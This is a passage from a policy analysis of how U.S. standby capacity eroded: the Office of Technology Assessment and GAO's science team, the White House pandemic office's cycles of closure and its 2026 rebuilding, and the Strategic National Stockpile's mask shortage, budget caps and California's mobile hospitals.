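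GAO's technology assessment work grew only after the agency opened a science and technology team in 2019, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. The team had 116 people in 2021, according to GAO (2022). *Science and Technology* (GAO, 2025) projected 175 for that year and counted 32 assessments since 2019. It also reported 53 two-page explainers, which typically take three months each, and more than 90 technical consultations for Congress in 2024. By April 2026, GAO listed 44 assessments since 2019, including those still under way, according to its acting head's testimony, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026).

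The two bodies are similar in size but not in how they work. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service, Houghton and GAO.

| | OTA before closure | GAO's science team, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Up to 143, plus contractors | 175 (projected) |
| In-depth studies | About 20 new projects a year | 6 assessments published in 2024 |
| Other work | Background papers, briefings, testimony | Audits, explainers, consultations |
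| Who starts a study | Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting it | Congress by request or by law, or GAO itself |
| Legal basis for assessments | The 1972 act | Instructions in committee reports |

The counts of studies are not strictly comparable, since OTA's projects varied in size. But GAO's team spends much of its time auditing federal science programmes, which OTA did not do. It published 67 such audits between 2019 and early 2025, about twice its number of assessments.

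In some ways GAO has learned from OTA's problems. It assigns senior officials as "ambassadors" to members who are neither chairs nor ranking members of a committee or subcommittee, and its chief scientist holds weekly office hours in a House office building. Its 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine offered 11 policy options, after earlier criticism that its reports offered few. GAO says it has "substantially closed" the gaps in scientific support that an outside review found in 2019. Although this is GAO's judgement of its own work, the growth in staff and consultations makes it believable.

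A team inside a larger agency is also exposed to that agency's budget cuts. In June 2025 a House spending bill proposed cutting GAO's funding by about half, to $415.4 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that the agency would immediately lose at least 2,200 people, or 63% of its workforce, according to the news site MeriTalk. He added that the cut would reverse the effort to build up scientific expertise. The attempt failed, according to Roll Call's *Legislative Branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026).

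Even so, GAO's budget has been flat since fiscal year 2024. Brown told senators that even if Congress granted the increase GAO requested, total staff would be 10.2% below its level at the end of that fiscal year. The science team may therefore be smaller than the 175 projected. Assessments are probably more exposed to cuts than audits, because GAO often starts assessments itself but gives priority to work that Congress requests or requires by law.

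### How large was the loss?

Congress is probably spending about as much on GAO's science team as it once spent on OTA, though part of the money pays for audits. OTA's last full budget was worth about $33 million in 2019 dollars. GAO's pay and benefits averaged about $215,000 per employee in fiscal year 2025, so a team of 175 would cost roughly $38 million a year at that average.

Some losses are also clear. Congress lost the unfinished studies, and then went seven years without a technology assessment from its own staff. It dispersed a group of specialists who knew how to turn technical disputes into options that both parties would read. It also lost the joint board, through which a few members of each party had become unusually well informed about science. GAO had its own reputation to build on, but a new office might again need a decade or more to earn the trust that OTA had by 1988.

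OTA's reports outlasted the office. OTA published a study of tanker safety and oil spills in 1975 and reissued it in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska. A good report can thus be kept in stock for a later emergency. But like other stocks it ages, and after 1995 there was no OTA staff to update the reports.

It is much harder to establish whether Congress made worse laws as a result. Mark Takano, a Democrat who has led recent efforts to revive the office, says Congress is "flying blind" (quoted in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). But there is no otherwise identical Congress that kept its OTA to compare it with, and Congress was also losing capacity in other ways. The National Academy of Public Administration, which carried out the 2019 review, found that the number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and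 2015. Harvard's Belfer Center concluded the same year that the core problem was the gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb. If so, fewer people might have had time to read OTA's work even if the office had survived.

Much of the evidence for OTA's value also comes from its supporters. Houghton credits one climate study with helping Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. But Houghton also claims in the same tribute that OTA's studies from 1985 to 1990 made clear that the end of centrally planned economies was inevitable, which should make readers cautious about the other claims. Houghton says Germany, France, Britain and several other countries copied or adapted the OTA model. This suggests that foreign governments thought such an office worth having, but it doesn't show how much OTA achieved.

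### Attempts to reopen it

Because the 1972 act is still in force, Congress could probably reopen OTA just by funding it. Congressional leaders would then appoint a new board, the board would choose a director, and the director would have to hire staff and find offices. Holt introduced bills in 2001 and 2003 to authorise $20 million a year, with 87 and 65 co-sponsors, but neither got out of committee. Later amendments would have provided only $2.5 million, and the House rejected one of them by 223 votes to 179 in 2016.

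The most successful attempt to restart the office came in 2019, when the House passed a spending bill that included $6 million for it. That was less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget, adjusted for inflation, and the final law did not include the money.

Other bills have tried to redesign the office. The 2019 version would have renamed it the Congressional Office of Technology, put more emphasis on rapid assessments and let any member request one, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. These changes address the complaints about speed and the small number of users. *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022), from the bill tracker LegiScan, lists 32 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans for a later House bill that died in committee. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement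 and Enhancement Act* (2023) lists one Democratic and one Republican sponsor for a 2023 Senate version, which did not advance either.

GAO's growth has made it harder to argue for reviving OTA. The National Academy of Public Administration did not evaluate reopening OTA in its 2019 review because it thought Congress had already given the job to GAO. Michael McCord, a member of the review panel, doubted that an office Congress had declined to fund for 25 years would have enough support to survive. The panel instead proposed a small office under a congressional science adviser. The *Tech CONNECT Act* (2026), a draft bill from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, would create such an adviser, whom either chamber could remove by resolution.

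Takano and four colleagues, including the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced the latest revival bill, H.R. 10946, on 29 October 2026. It would require the office to answer questions within two weeks and to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service (Will 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). Fast answers could win the office more users, but they would also make it more like the Congressional Research Service, which already answers most requests within hours, days or weeks. That would make the old charge of duplication harder to rebut.

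The bill had only about two months to pass before the Congress ended, and by early December there was no sign of further action. It includes no funding, so even if it passed, the office could not open until Congress separately appropriated the money.

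## What happened to the White House pandemic office?

The White House pandemic office is a small team that advises the president on outbreaks and coordinates federal agencies' work on them. Presidents have created, merged and emptied teams like it several times since 1998. In 2022 Congress tried to make the latest version permanent by writing it into law. That law, like the one behind OTA, is still in force, but by the end of June 2025 the office had no staff.

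The White House needs a pandemic team because no single agency is in charge of biosecurity, the protection of people against dangerous germs and toxins. The field includes laboratory security, parts of public health and international diplomacy, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A former official told the news site NOTUS that agencies sometimes struggle to coordinate on their own and "somebody needs to break the tie" (*The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*). The standby capacity is a few people who know the agencies well and have enough standing to settle their disputes.

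### A cycle of creation and closure

Most of these teams have been part of the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's main forum for security policy. The staff is divided into directorates, each led by a senior director.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1998 | President Clinton adds a health-security adviser to the NSC staff |
| 2001–02 | President George W. Bush drops the post, then creates a biodefence post after the anthrax letters of 2001 |
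| 2009 | President Obama folds the biodefence work into a merged security staff |
| October 2014 | Obama appoints a temporary Ebola coordinator |
| By 2016 | The NSC has a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense |
| May 2018 | President Trump's administration merges the directorate into a larger one |
| January 2021 | President Biden restores it |
| December 2022 | Congress creates a separate Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy |
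| Summer 2023 | The new office opens |
| June 2025 | Its last staff leave |
| July 2026 | The White House appoints a new director |

Several of the revivals followed an outbreak or attack, but the 2014 Ebola appointment came during an outbreak. For weeks the White House had stressed that a widespread American outbreak was unlikely. Then a man with Ebola travelled to Dallas, and failures in his care came to light. Obama responded by naming Ron Klain as Ebola coordinator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House names Ebola czar as it steps up response* (2014). Klain was a political crisis manager with no medical background, but he reported directly to the president's homeland security and national security advisers, according to Illinois Public Media's *White House Appoints An Ebola ‘Czar’*.

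A president can thus appoint a well-connected coordinator in a day. But Obama appointed Klain only after the disease had reached the United States, so Klain started work mid-emergency. The directorate that followed was meant to have people with the same access in place before the next outbreak.

### What did the 2018 merger remove?

As COVID-19 spread in March 2020, Beth Cameron, who had led the directorate under Obama, wrote in the Washington Post that the White House had dissolved an office dedicated to spotting outbreaks early and preparing for them. She argued that this had left the country less ready. Tim Morrison, who ran the larger unit that absorbed the directorate, replied in the same paper that the administration had dissolved nothing. It had combined three overlapping directorates, covering arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health, into a unit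 he considered stronger.

The evidence on staff numbers is mixed. In his reply, Morrison says he inherited a "strong and skilled staff", who drafted the National Biodefense Strategy of 2018 and an executive order on influenza vaccines, and coordinated the American response to an Ebola epidemic in Congo. This is good evidence that expertise survived the merger. But Morrison also agreed that the administration had shrunk the NSC staff as a whole, which he defended as a correction of earlier "bloat", and his account doesn't establish how many health posts were lost.

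Cameron's case is stronger on seniority. Before the merger, a senior director, the retired rear admiral Timothy Ziemer, worked only on health security and biodefence. Ziemer left in May 2018 and the White House did not replace him. After the merger, Morrison held the same rank but covered nuclear and chemical weapons as well as pandemics.

Access is harder to judge from outside. Morrison formally had the same access to the national security adviser as Ziemer, but with three subjects to cover, he would have had to choose which to raise. Health security had also lost a more senior ally the month before, when Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser and a prominent supporter of biodefence, left.

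The case for keeping this work inside a larger security staff is reasonable, and not only Republicans make it. Raj Panjabi, who later ran health security at the NSC under Biden, told KVIA that the NSC's strong policy-making process makes it easier to get things done. He added that its staff can use a separate computer system sometimes needed to deal with the rest of the government. A combined unit also makes sense in the first days of an outbreak, when nobody may know whether its source is natural, accidental or deliberate.

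The administration closed a dedicated unit and lost its senior leader, but it kept at least some of the staff and much of the work, so "dissolved" and "merged" are both fair descriptions. The argument over which word to use has distracted from the more useful question of how much time senior officials spent on pandemics afterwards.

It is also unclear whether the merger weakened the US response to COVID-19. According to TIME, health experts argued that the closure contributed to the erratic federal response in early 2020. It may have, but the directorate only gave advice, and Trump was saying in public that the virus would "go away without a vaccine". Its staff might have raised the alarm sooner and been ignored, much as the administration had not used a written pandemic playbook from the Obama years. Morrison's examples don't settle the matter either, because helping to contain Ebola in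 Congo is a different task from coordinating hospitals, states and test manufacturers at home.

### A permanent office with borrowed staff

After COVID-19, Congress tried to make it harder for presidents to close the office. The law, *42 U.S.C. § 300hh-3*, establishes the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy within the president's executive office, led by a director the president appoints. Counsel Stack's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* dates the law to 29 December 2022. The director must serve as the president's principal adviser on pandemic preparedness, according to CustomsMobile's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*. These provisions put into law the seniority and access that were in dispute in 2018.

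Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general, became the first director in 2023. The NSC kept its own health-security team, which Panjabi says handled global threats while the new office handled domestic ones. The two worked closely, but the president now had two groups of advisers on a subject that is hard to split into global and domestic parts.

In 2024 the office worked largely on a strain of bird flu that had spread to dairy cattle and infected at least 66 people. According to TIME, it organised the response across the health and agriculture departments, worked with states to expand milk testing, and oversaw payments to drug companies for millions more doses of vaccine. Nikki Romanik, its deputy director, says in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* that the office also mapped spending on emergency medical products across the whole government to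 find gaps. Most accounts of the office's value come from people who worked there, and they show that it was busy but not how much worse the agencies would have done without it.

A Biden official told TIME that the office cost about $2 million in 2024, less than a tenth of OTA's last full budget even before adjusting for inflation. Biden asked Congress for $6.2 million to enlarge the staff in 2025.

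The true cost was probably higher, because 14 of the office's 18 staff in January 2025 were career officials on temporary assignment from other agencies, and agencies often keep paying the employees they lend. At GAO's average of about $215,000 per employee, a staff of 18 would cost $3.9 million a year. That is still about a fifth of the annual cost of replacing the 100 million masks in the earlier example.

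Borrowing staff also brings in expertise that a small office could not afford to keep. David Relman, an infectious diseases specialist at Stanford, spent six months of a sabbatical at the White House office as a senior adviser, according to the Stanford Department of Medicine's *Preparing for the Next Pandemic*. But borrowed staff have jobs to go back to, so an office that relies on them shrinks unless somebody keeps recruiting. Recruiting is most likely to stop when the president changes.

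### How it emptied

Trump told TIME in April 2024 that the office was a "way of giving out pork" and that he would probably disband it, because "we can mobilize" when necessary. By January 2025 he could not abolish it without Congress, but TIME pointed out that he could still deny it resources and leave its senior posts empty.

That is roughly what happened. The political appointees left when Biden did, and several of the borrowed officials went back to their agencies. Romanik says the new administration inherited six staff, that all six had left by the end of June 2025, and that nobody had replaced Friedrichs as director.

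Reports of the office's size vary. NOTUS gives a peak of 15 employees in 2024, TIME counted 18 in January 2025, and Romanik writes of more than 20. The counts may differ partly because some include short-term advisers such as Relman. The Philadelphia Inquirer's figure of up to 30 covers everyone in the White House who worked on biological security, including the NSC's team.

The NSC kept some of this capacity for a few months. News outlets reported in February 2025 that Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, would lead the pandemic office, and NOTUS still describes him as its former head. Romanik says this appointment never happened and Parker instead became the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response. He worked with a small team left over from the Biden years, but that team also shrank. He resigned in July 2025, leaving the White House with no senior official responsible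 for pandemics.

The law did not prevent any of this. It created a director's post, but only the president could fill it. The post sat vacant, and the borrowed staff left as their assignments ended. The office's supporters had no vote to fight, unlike supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress closed with a public vote on its funding.

### A year of stopgaps

The White House kept working on biological threats, but it relied on a changing group of people with other jobs or limited experience. Three former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the group included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from the research organisation RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor. At times, they said, nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity.

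The clearest sign of harm is that two policies were late. In May 2025, Trump signed an executive order that required officials to revise, by August, a policy on how companies that sell custom-made genetic material should screen their customers. A year after that deadline, the revision had not appeared. The order also called for new guidance on "gain-of-function" research, which can make germs more dangerous, with a final deadline of 180 days. That guidance was still missing when NOTUS published its report in July 2026, though the administration had released a policy by mid-August.

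A former official blamed the second delay on constant turnover among the White House staff who handled these issues. That is plausible, since agencies have to agree on such rules and someone must keep the negotiations moving. Disagreement over the rules' content may also have slowed the work. A White House official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the administration was strengthening a Biden-era policy that had been inadequate despite all the staff who worked on it.

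Friedrichs says the cuts have "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. He is well placed to know, though he is also defending his own office. *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, a September 2026 article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is more sympathetic to the reorganisation. It argues that moving pandemic work into the NSC reunited it with the rest of biodefence, and that a new structure is not in itself a loss of preparedness. But it also concludes that staff cuts left the White House with too few people, and calls for more staff before the next crisis. In 2018 people could disagree about how to describe a merger, but in 2025 the NSC unit that took over the pandemic work also lost its staff.

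### Rebuilding in 2026

In early July 2026, as Ebola spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the White House appointed Sara Brenner to lead the pandemic office. Brenner, a doctor, had been second-in-command at the Food and Drug Administration. At about the same time, Rachel Idowu, a government epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the National Security Council to direct its work on biological emergencies.

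The White House pandemic office went from 15 employees in 2024 to one in 2026. In its original report, NOTUS counted one person in the office, Brenner, and a second, Idowu, at the NSC. Many people have since repeated that the office itself had two employees, as does SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026).

The old law made this restart easier because Brenner could step into an existing post with defined duties, but it did not bring back the team. Former officials praised both appointees, and one thought Idowu could "do the work of two or three", but all five who spoke to NOTUS said limited staffing put the country at risk of being underprepared. That month, the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) filed requests for the plans now guiding the federal response, saying it was unclear what they were.

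Trump's claim that the government can mobilise when it needs to is therefore half right. The White House filled the top job quickly once it wanted to, as Obama had with Klain. But the office had been empty for a year, and its new head started during an epidemic, with no staff of her own.

Fear of AI is now a second reason to rebuild. A Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer on 17 August 2026 reported that the White House was working to strengthen defences against biological attack as officials worried that AI could make deadly germs easier to create. OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. Politico had reported a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official.

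These steps show that officials were paying attention, but they are not the same as hiring specialists. The White House told NOTUS that Brenner's job was to help with "multiple ongoing outbreaks", so the clearest addition to its staff was a response to Ebola more than to AI. There may still be time to recruit before the worst AI-related threats arrive. Crystal Grant, a researcher at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the "ultimate fears are a ways out".

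Even the small team of July may not last. On 30 November 2026 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. chose Brenner as the next acting head of the FDA. The official she is replacing will soon leave, according to *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief* (Bettelheim, 2026). Brenner had been at the pandemic office for about five months, on loan from the health department. Neither ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) nor CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* mentions a successor there. If she gives up her post at the pandemic office and the White House has hired nobody else, the office will be empty again.

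## How did the Strategic National Stockpile run down?

Unlike the White House pandemic office, the Strategic National Stockpile never lost all its staff or funding. Congress gave it $705 million for fiscal year 2020, but when COVID-19 arrived it held only about 12 million N95 masks, less than four days' supply by the standard the government later adopted.

### What it holds and who decides

The stockpile's contents were worth about $11.6 billion in March 2026, according to *Strategic National Stockpile Overview*, a presentation by one of its officials (Christie, 2026). Most are in warehouses at undisclosed locations. The packages designed to arrive anywhere within 12 hours make up less than 5% of the total. Victims of some chemical weapons need treatment within minutes, so the stockpile also places antidotes in more than 1,340 locations around the country.

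The health secretary decides what to buy. The law calls for supplies in amounts that are "appropriate and practicable" and mentions bioterrorism, but it lets the secretary decide which other emergencies to prepare for and how much to stock. According to the Congressional Research Service, the stockpile's managers see their job as providing a "short-term, stopgap buffer" when other supplies run short. They had not planned to supply the whole country through a long emergency.

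The advisory group's main tool is an annual review. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) describes how experts ranked each product on five criteria:

- how critical it was in an emergency
- how many threats it could address
- how well it worked
- how easy and cheap it was to maintain
- how easily people could use it

The review also set a target quantity for each type of product, based on scenario estimates such as the number of people who would need treatment. Purchases were planned three years ahead, so the 2016 review guided those for fiscal year 2019.

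The health department then completed no reviews in 2017, 2018 or 2019. It had begun reorganising the advisory group in 2017 because the official in charge thought decisions by consensus took too long, and nobody was responsible for the reviews during the reorganisation. In this case the organisation decayed rather than the goods. The missed reviews probably had little to do with the mask shortage, because they would have guided purchases for fiscal years 2020 to 2022, and the stockpile had failed to replace its masks long before then.

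### Where the masks went

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, says the stockpile sent out "more than 85 million" N95s in the 2009 influenza pandemic. That number and the figure of 85.1 million come from the same National Academies report. In 2010 an association of state health officials urged the government to replenish the masks for future events.

The government never replaced most of the stockpile's protective equipment. Officials told GAO that most of what it held before COVID-19 dated from the response to the 2009 pandemic, for which Congress had provided emergency money. Once that money ran out, replacements had to come from the regular budget. Between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, the health department made no purchase of $1 million or more in protective equipment for the stockpile.

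Counts of what remained also vary. GAO lists 12.6 million N95s in December 2019, and ProPublica reports 12 million in late February 2020. The figure of 30 million sometimes given for early 2020 probably refers to surgical masks, which fit more loosely and filter less well, since GAO lists 30.8 million of those. Expired masks may explain the smaller differences. A mask bought in 2009 or 2010 with a five-year shelf life would have lost its approval by about 2015, even if it still filtered well.

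Replacing the masks would have helped but would not have prevented the shortage. The government later set a goal of holding 300 million N95s, enough for 90 days, which implies using about 100 million a month. If it had replaced all 85 million, the stockpile would have held just under 98 million, about a month's supply. The Congressional Research Service likewise concludes that demand would probably still have exceeded supply. But a month's supply would have been valuable in the spring of 2020, when factories were still increasing output.

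### How much did budget caps matter?

ProPublica traces the shortage to Obama-era budget fights. In 2011 the administration asked Congress for $655 million for the stockpile, an increase of about 10%. Nicole Lurie, then the health department's preparedness chief, says this was meant to pay for replenishment. Republicans had just won control of the House and wanted to cut spending. Congress provided $534 million for fiscal year 2012, about 10% less than the year before.

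Automatic cuts across the government followed in 2013. ProPublica estimates that the stockpile would have received $321 million more by the end of Obama's presidency if Congress had kept funding at its 2010 level. Yearly figures from the Congressional Research Service add up to a similar shortfall, $319 million for fiscal years 2011 to 2016. Adjusted for inflation, the shortfall was about $625 million in 2021 dollars, and the stockpile's funding did not regain its 2010 purchasing power until fiscal year 2020.

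Congress and the executive branch shared responsibility. For 2013 the administration requested only $486 million, saying that "the current fiscal climate necessitates scaling back". Denny Rehberg, the Republican who had written the House's lower figure the year before, asked how such a large reduction could leave preparedness unaffected. GAO found that in most years after 2009 Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the president requested. ProPublica found that Congress gave more than President Trump requested for each of fiscal years 2018 to 2020. Officials told GAO that the requests did not always reflect the stockpile's full needs, because the department had to weigh those needs against its other priorities.

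The caps also can't explain why masks in particular ran short. At $1 each, 85 million masks would have cost $85 million, about a quarter of what ProPublica says the stockpile lost. Replacing them as they expired would have cost an average of $17 million a year, or 3% of the 2012 budget. The stockpile's budget could have covered this even under the caps, but only by buying less of something else.

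### Why anthrax and smallpox came first

At a hearing on the 2013 request, Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius told Rehberg that the department would give priority to replacing expiring products such as smallpox vaccines and anthrax treatments.

Later spending followed the same pattern. From fiscal years 2015 to 2021, the department committed $4.8 billion to products for the stockpile, excluding COVID-19 money. Nearly $3.5 billion of that went to products against anthrax and smallpox, and about $6 million, or 0.1%, went to protective equipment.

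There is a good case for putting anthrax and smallpox first. Someone attacked the United States with anthrax in 2001, and most people today have no immunity to smallpox. Hospitals have no reason to keep vaccines for either disease, whereas masks are widely available in normal times, experts told ProPublica. A planner who can afford only vaccines or masks might reasonably buy the vaccines, because nobody else will hold them. The smallpox vaccine also proved useful against mpox, when the stockpile sent out doses during the 2022 outbreak.

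The government is also the main customer for some of these products, so its orders keep the factories open. The 2016 review named five products that the government should buy to preserve the capacity to make them. Four were for anthrax or smallpox, and all four came from one manufacturer. The government spent $1.7 billion on those four between 2015 and 2021, more than a third of the stockpile's total purchases, so part of the spending on stocks went towards keeping production lines open.

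Critics can reply that being able to buy masks in normal times is a poor reason to stockpile very few, because in a pandemic hospitals around the world all want more at once. Products with one maker and one main buyer also face little competition, which may raise the price the government pays. In December 2019 the department projected that anthrax and smallpox products would cost $1.04 billion in fiscal year 2022, more than the $845 million Congress gave the entire stockpile that year.

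The best argument against the department's choice is that an extra dollar would have bought more protection if spent on masks than on anthrax and smallpox. Replacing the 85 million masks would have cost about 2% of what the department spent on those two threats between 2015 and 2021. The last 2% of that spending probably did no more good than a month's supply of masks would have, although the classified threat assessments might show otherwise. Some officials were willing to make such cuts, since earlier reviews had proposed holding less anthrax vaccine to save money.

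The stockpile was short of other products besides masks, and in July 2021 it held less than the recommended quantity of most product types. One official told GAO that meeting every target would cost billions of dollars more each year. The 2020 and 2021 reviews recommended closing every gap but did not rank the gaps or estimate the cost of closing them. The lack of a ranking made it hard for Congress and the department to judge whether the next $17 million should go to masks.

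### New products bring new bills

The stockpile's commitments also grew faster than its budget. A separate programme, Project BioShield, pays companies to develop medicines against biological, chemical and nuclear threats, then buys the first supplies. By 2022 it had added 22 products to the stockpile. Once regulators approve a product, the stockpile is normally expected to pay for replacements from its own budget.

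As with masks bought with emergency money, one budget pays for the purchase and another for the upkeep. For fiscal year 2022, officials estimated that the stockpile would need $672 million to take over all the products due to move from development funding. The cost of maintaining what it already held brought the estimate to $1.8 billion, about twice its appropriation.

Storage, transport and staff accounted for about a third of the stockpile's spending in recent years. The director had earlier estimated that storage cost less than two cents per dollar of product. The two figures are consistent because the inventory is worth many times a year's budget, so even a small percentage of its value can be a large sum relative to the money available to buy more.

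### Testing instead of replacing

The government can postpone some replacements by testing ageing medicines and extending their expiry dates. The Defense Department and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up the Shelf Life Extension Program for this in 1986. Agencies pay the FDA to test samples from their stock periodically.

If testing extends a drug's shelf life from four years to six, the stockpile replaces a sixth of its supply each year instead of a quarter. This cuts the annual cost of replacement by a third, not counting the cost of testing.

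A shelf-life extension covers only one manufacturing batch stored under the same conditions, so a passing test result for one warehouse's supply does not automatically apply to another's. Products eventually fail, and the FDA has to keep testing them until they do. As of July 2022, only federal stockpiles could join the programme, although manufacturers and the FDA had other ways to extend some expiry dates. N95 respirators depend on approval from a different agency, NIOSH.

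Extending shelf lives can also undermine another of the stockpile's aims, which is to keep manufacturers ready to produce. A factory that survives on government orders gets fewer of them when each batch lasts longer. The government may then have to buy doses it doesn't yet need or find another way to pay the manufacturer to stay ready.

### California's hospitals in storage

California built its own stockpile at about the same time, then gave up most of it to save much smaller sums than it had spent. In 2006 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, worried about bird flu, proposed $400 million in one-time spending on emergency medicine. California Healthline's *State Analyst Questions Emergency Preparedness Proposal* lists about $100 million for ventilators, $50 million for masks and $12 million for two mobile hospitals. The California Department of Finance (2006) planned to buy 7,183 ventilators,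 enough to double the number in the state.

The state bought less than this of some supplies and more of others. According to Good Morning America, it spent $200 million on supplies including 50 million masks, 2,400 portable ventilators and three 200-bed mobile hospitals. CalMatters reports that the stockpile had kits for another 21,000 patient beds.

The three hospitals cost $18.3 million, and keeping them ready cost $1.7 million a year, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. The wider stock of beds and equipment was worth $166 million and cost $5.8 million a year to store and maintain, according to California Healthline's *State Mulls Donating, Selling Reserve Medical Equipment*. Annual upkeep was therefore about 9% of the purchase price for the hospitals and about 3.5% of the value of the wider stock.

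In 2011 California faced a $26 billion deficit, and Governor Jerry Brown proposed ending the upkeep of the hospitals. Legislators from both parties agreed, and some considered selling the equipment on eBay. A legislator who opposed the cut warned in the Los Angeles Times' *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011) that neglected hospitals would be practically useless in a disaster. Staff would first have to test and recalibrate the equipment and replace the medicines.

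As a stopgap, state officials let the manufacturer, Blu-Med, lease two of the three hospitals to other governments, and in return Blu-Med waived its $1 million annual fee for a year, according to the California Legislature (2013). But an earthquake might have struck while those two were away. To save more money, officials also moved Southern California's only mobile hospital out of the region, the Idyllwild Town Crier (2013) reported.

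The state stopped paying to store the other supplies and asked local health departments to take what they could before it disposed of the rest (UCSF, 2012). San Francisco's health and emergency departments had no spare warehouse. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found room for two sets of supplies, each able to support 50 patients for one to two weeks.

In 2016, California legislators tried to restore the upkeep money with a bill that would have provided $2 million to maintain the hospitals (California Legislature, 2016). The Assembly passed it 80 to 0, but it died in a Senate committee (California Legislature, *Complete Bill History*, 2016).

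California still had some useful supplies when COVID-19 arrived. KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu, Officials Keep Close Eye* reports that the state released 21 million N95 masks, some of them past their expiry date. Officials divided up the mobile hospitals, and overcrowded hospitals used the tents for emergency care and triage. The tents at times nearly doubled a hospital's emergency space, according to an account published by ASPR TRACIE, a federal information service for health planners. California could no longer open a complete hospital at short notice, but the tents had survived without much upkeep.

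The state also had to buy supplies in a panic. Local News Matters (2020) reports that the state signed a $1 billion mask contract in April 2020 and wired nearly half a billion dollars to a company that had existed for three days. Bankers raised concerns about fraud, and the state got its money back.

Comparing the $1 billion with the $5.8 million saved each year is unfair, because the $5.8 million paid only for storage and maintenance. Keeping 50 million masks in date would have cost roughly another $10 million a year at $1 each. The contract also supplied far more masks than the old stockpile ever held, with nearly 300 million N95s received or about to arrive by July 2020.

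The decision to give up the hospitals was also closer than it looks, because nine years of saved upkeep came to about $15 million, not far below the original price of all three. If California could have bought three new hospitals at the original price in March 2020, giving up the old ones would have cost it very little. But it would have been competing with other governments for medical equipment that month.

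### Refilled after COVID-19

Congress refilled the federal stockpile with another round of emergency money. By February 2022 the health department planned to spend $13.9 billion of COVID-19 funds on it, more than sixteen times that year's regular budget. GAO's figures show how the contents changed:

| Item | December 2019 | February 2022 | Goal for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 masks | 12.6 million | 626 million | 300 million |
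| Surgical masks | 30.8 million | 412 million | 400 million |
| Gloves | 16.9 million | 4.3 billion | 4.5 billion |
| Gowns and coveralls | 4.8 million | 79 million | 265 million |
| Ventilators | 19,000 | 158,000 | 168,000 |

After the rush to buy, the stockpile held more than twice its goal for N95s but less than a third of its goal for gowns.

The new stock will be expensive to keep. At $1 a mask and a five-year shelf life, replacing 300 million N95s as they expire costs an average of $60 million a year, and replacing 626 million costs $125 million. Masks with that shelf life bought in 2020 and 2021 have been expiring in 2025 and 2026. In 2022 officials also expected to pay $111 million a year to store, maintain and repair the ventilators, or about $700 for each machine.

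The regular budget has grown, but probably not by enough. The stockpile received $980 million in fiscal year 2025 and $1 billion in 2026, according to ASPR (2026), the preparedness office that runs it. The Alliance for Biosecurity (2025), an industry group that lobbies for larger budgets, reports that the government's multi-year plan put the need at $1.588 billion.

A rough calculation suggests a gap between the stockpile's budget and the cost of replacing expired products. If the products in an $11.6 billion inventory lasted ten years on average, replacing them would cost $1.16 billion a year. That is more than the whole budget, which also has to cover warehouses and staff. The gap could be smaller, because Project BioShield pays for some replacements and equipment such as ventilators may last longer than ten years. But some of the most important products, such as anthrax vaccine, last only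 four years.

### Passing the job to the states

Since 2025 the federal government has asked states and local governments to hold more of the supplies. An executive order in March 2025 called for more state and local preparedness, and in December the stockpile's managers published guidance dividing products into three types. Christie's presentation sets out the scheme:

| Type of product | Who should hold it |
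|---|---|
| Not sold commercially | The federal stockpile |
| Sold commercially but scarce in emergencies | Both |
| Sold commercially | States, local governments and tribes |

This turns the old reasoning about anthrax and masks into formal policy. It makes sense for the federal government to hold the products nobody else can buy, and local supplies can reach patients sooner. But N95s seem to belong in the shared category, where each level of government can hope the other will pay.

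The stockpile has also given equipment away. By March 2026 it had sent out 42 Federal Medical Stations, which are sets of beds and supplies that turn a building into a temporary medical shelter. Together they have room for 6,700 patients. It planned to offer up to 17 more. Recipients presumably take on the upkeep too, as California did with its mobile hospitals. At that point, the White House and the health department were still discussing what to do with protective equipment.

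In an article, ASPR (2026) calls state and local stockpiles the "primary, first-line source" of commercially sold products. It praises North Dakota's stockpile as robust but acknowledges that no federal money is dedicated to setting up or maintaining such stockpiles. The administration's 2027 budget request (ASPR, 2026) would maintain the federal stockpile, help fill a separate reserve of drug ingredients and seek to eliminate "Federal-State redundancies". A second stock protects against the first running out, though some of the overlap may be waste.

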